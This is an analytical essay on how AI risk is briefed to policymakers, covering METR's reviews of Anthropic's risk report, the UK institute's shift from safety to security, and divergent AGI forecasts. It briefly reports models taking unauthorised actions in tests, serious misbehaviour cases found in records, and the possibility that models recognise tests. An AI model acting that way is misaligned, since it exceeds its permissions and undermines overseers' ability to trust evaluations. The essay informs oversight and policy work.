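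Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the four cases. Gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led its staff to the fourth before METR read the evidence. A much wider search, of 481 million records, found no others as serious.

Campaigners also borrow from nuclear history. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group argues that Congress should create an AI regulator as it did for nuclear power, when the country "did not wait for a reactor to melt down". The comparison gives legislators a familiar model, but the history is wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, nine years after a reactor near Detroit partly melted down. The true history is arguably a better argument for acting early.

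### What METR could confirm

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models whose goals differ from what their developers intended) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways this argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

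METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

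A briefer could accurately tell a minister that independent experts agreed with Anthropic. But the experts' reason for agreeing will stop applying as models improve, and a one-line summary would drop that caveat first.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not run their own tests or search the company's records. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

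METR got more access for its next reviews, but could publish less of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, as the bird flu board did with its classified briefing, although METR at least described what was missing.

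### From AI safety to AI security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also had an economic reason, hoping that protecting people from serious harm would raise public confidence in AI and encourage its use. Ministers argued in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without first reducing its risks.

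When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle's new list included neither of these. eWeek cited the 2023 promise in calling the change a significant departure. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed to a second announcement on the same day, an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The government was therefore seeking to work with a company whose models its institute tests. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because it saw the government turning towards military uses of AI systems that have their own security weaknesses.

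Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ministers had stopped mentioning loss of control in their announcement, but the later record mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth on that risk. The institute's scientists kept studying it, the institute funded research on keeping AI systems under control, and its staff reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during tests in July 2026.

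Bias is a better test of whether security bodies prefer dangers with an enemy. Researchers had documented biased software for years, so the evidence was at least as good as that on biological weapons, and the harm was already happening. Bias involved no enemy or weapon, and the institute stopped working on it. The government could fairly answer that Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, and that losing thousands of lives would be much worse, but the strength of the evidence alone does not explain the choice.

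### The case for security language

Putting a risk in security terms got quick results in April 2026. Within ten days, a president's chief of staff met with the head of a company that her government was fighting in court. A general paper on the long-term dangers of AI would probably not have led to a meeting that quickly.

Security agencies can also run tests that few others can. Britain's institute could draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which sees real attacks, and on defence scientists who know what makes a weapon work. A civilian regulator starting from scratch would need years to recruit such people, and might never learn what foreign intelligence services can do. Much of the best public evidence on loss of control has come from cybersecurity tests, because they give a model a difficult goal and a realistic network to pursue it in.

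Speed also matters because AI companies release new models every few months. In 2026, officials used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The same power lets officials act just as quickly when they are mistaken, and the people affected may be unable to see the evidence. Keeping the encryption discoveries secret protected users, but the rules for reviewing new models didn't need to be secret.

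An adviser can use the attention that security framing attracts and still keep the original argument about AI risk. Someone who briefs officials on the theft of AI models could add that even a perfectly guarded model might do harm in its owner's hands. The officials may have no response to that risk, but they will know that preventing theft doesn't remove it.

### Two forecasts, 2027 and 2050

The choice of expert can change a briefing as much as the wording does. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

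The two groups answered different questions. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. The panel had to consider every office profession, from law to accounting, and to assume that the milestone would arrive this century.

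Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because the groups also disagree about when AI will reach similar milestones. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone roughly as demanding as the panel's.

The later forecast uses newer evidence. The panel answered in April and May, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations "haven't changed much". METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and the same arithmetic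 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution.

In August even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprising result is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to check the measurement. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the underlying evidence from METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues also use other methods, which mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they call METR's work their biggest single source.

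Recent forecasting records are a reason to take early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had some interest in this conclusion, having argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he also found his own forecasts too slow. Eighteen months of results are weaker evidence about whether AI will master every profession by 2028 or 2050.

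A briefer who wanted a crash programme could tell a minister that experts expect AI to replace researchers next year, and leave out the condition that nobody slows it down. The minister might then think the outcome is inevitable, when governments could influence it. A briefer who wanted no action could say that experts do not expect this until 2050, but that date is for a different milestone and leaves out the panel members who gave much earlier ones. Averaging the two dates to get about 2038 would not help, because the forecasts answer different questions. The minister could instead ask both groups how likely it is that AI will be doing most of a leading company's research by the end of 2027, and what each would expect to see by next summer if the other were right.
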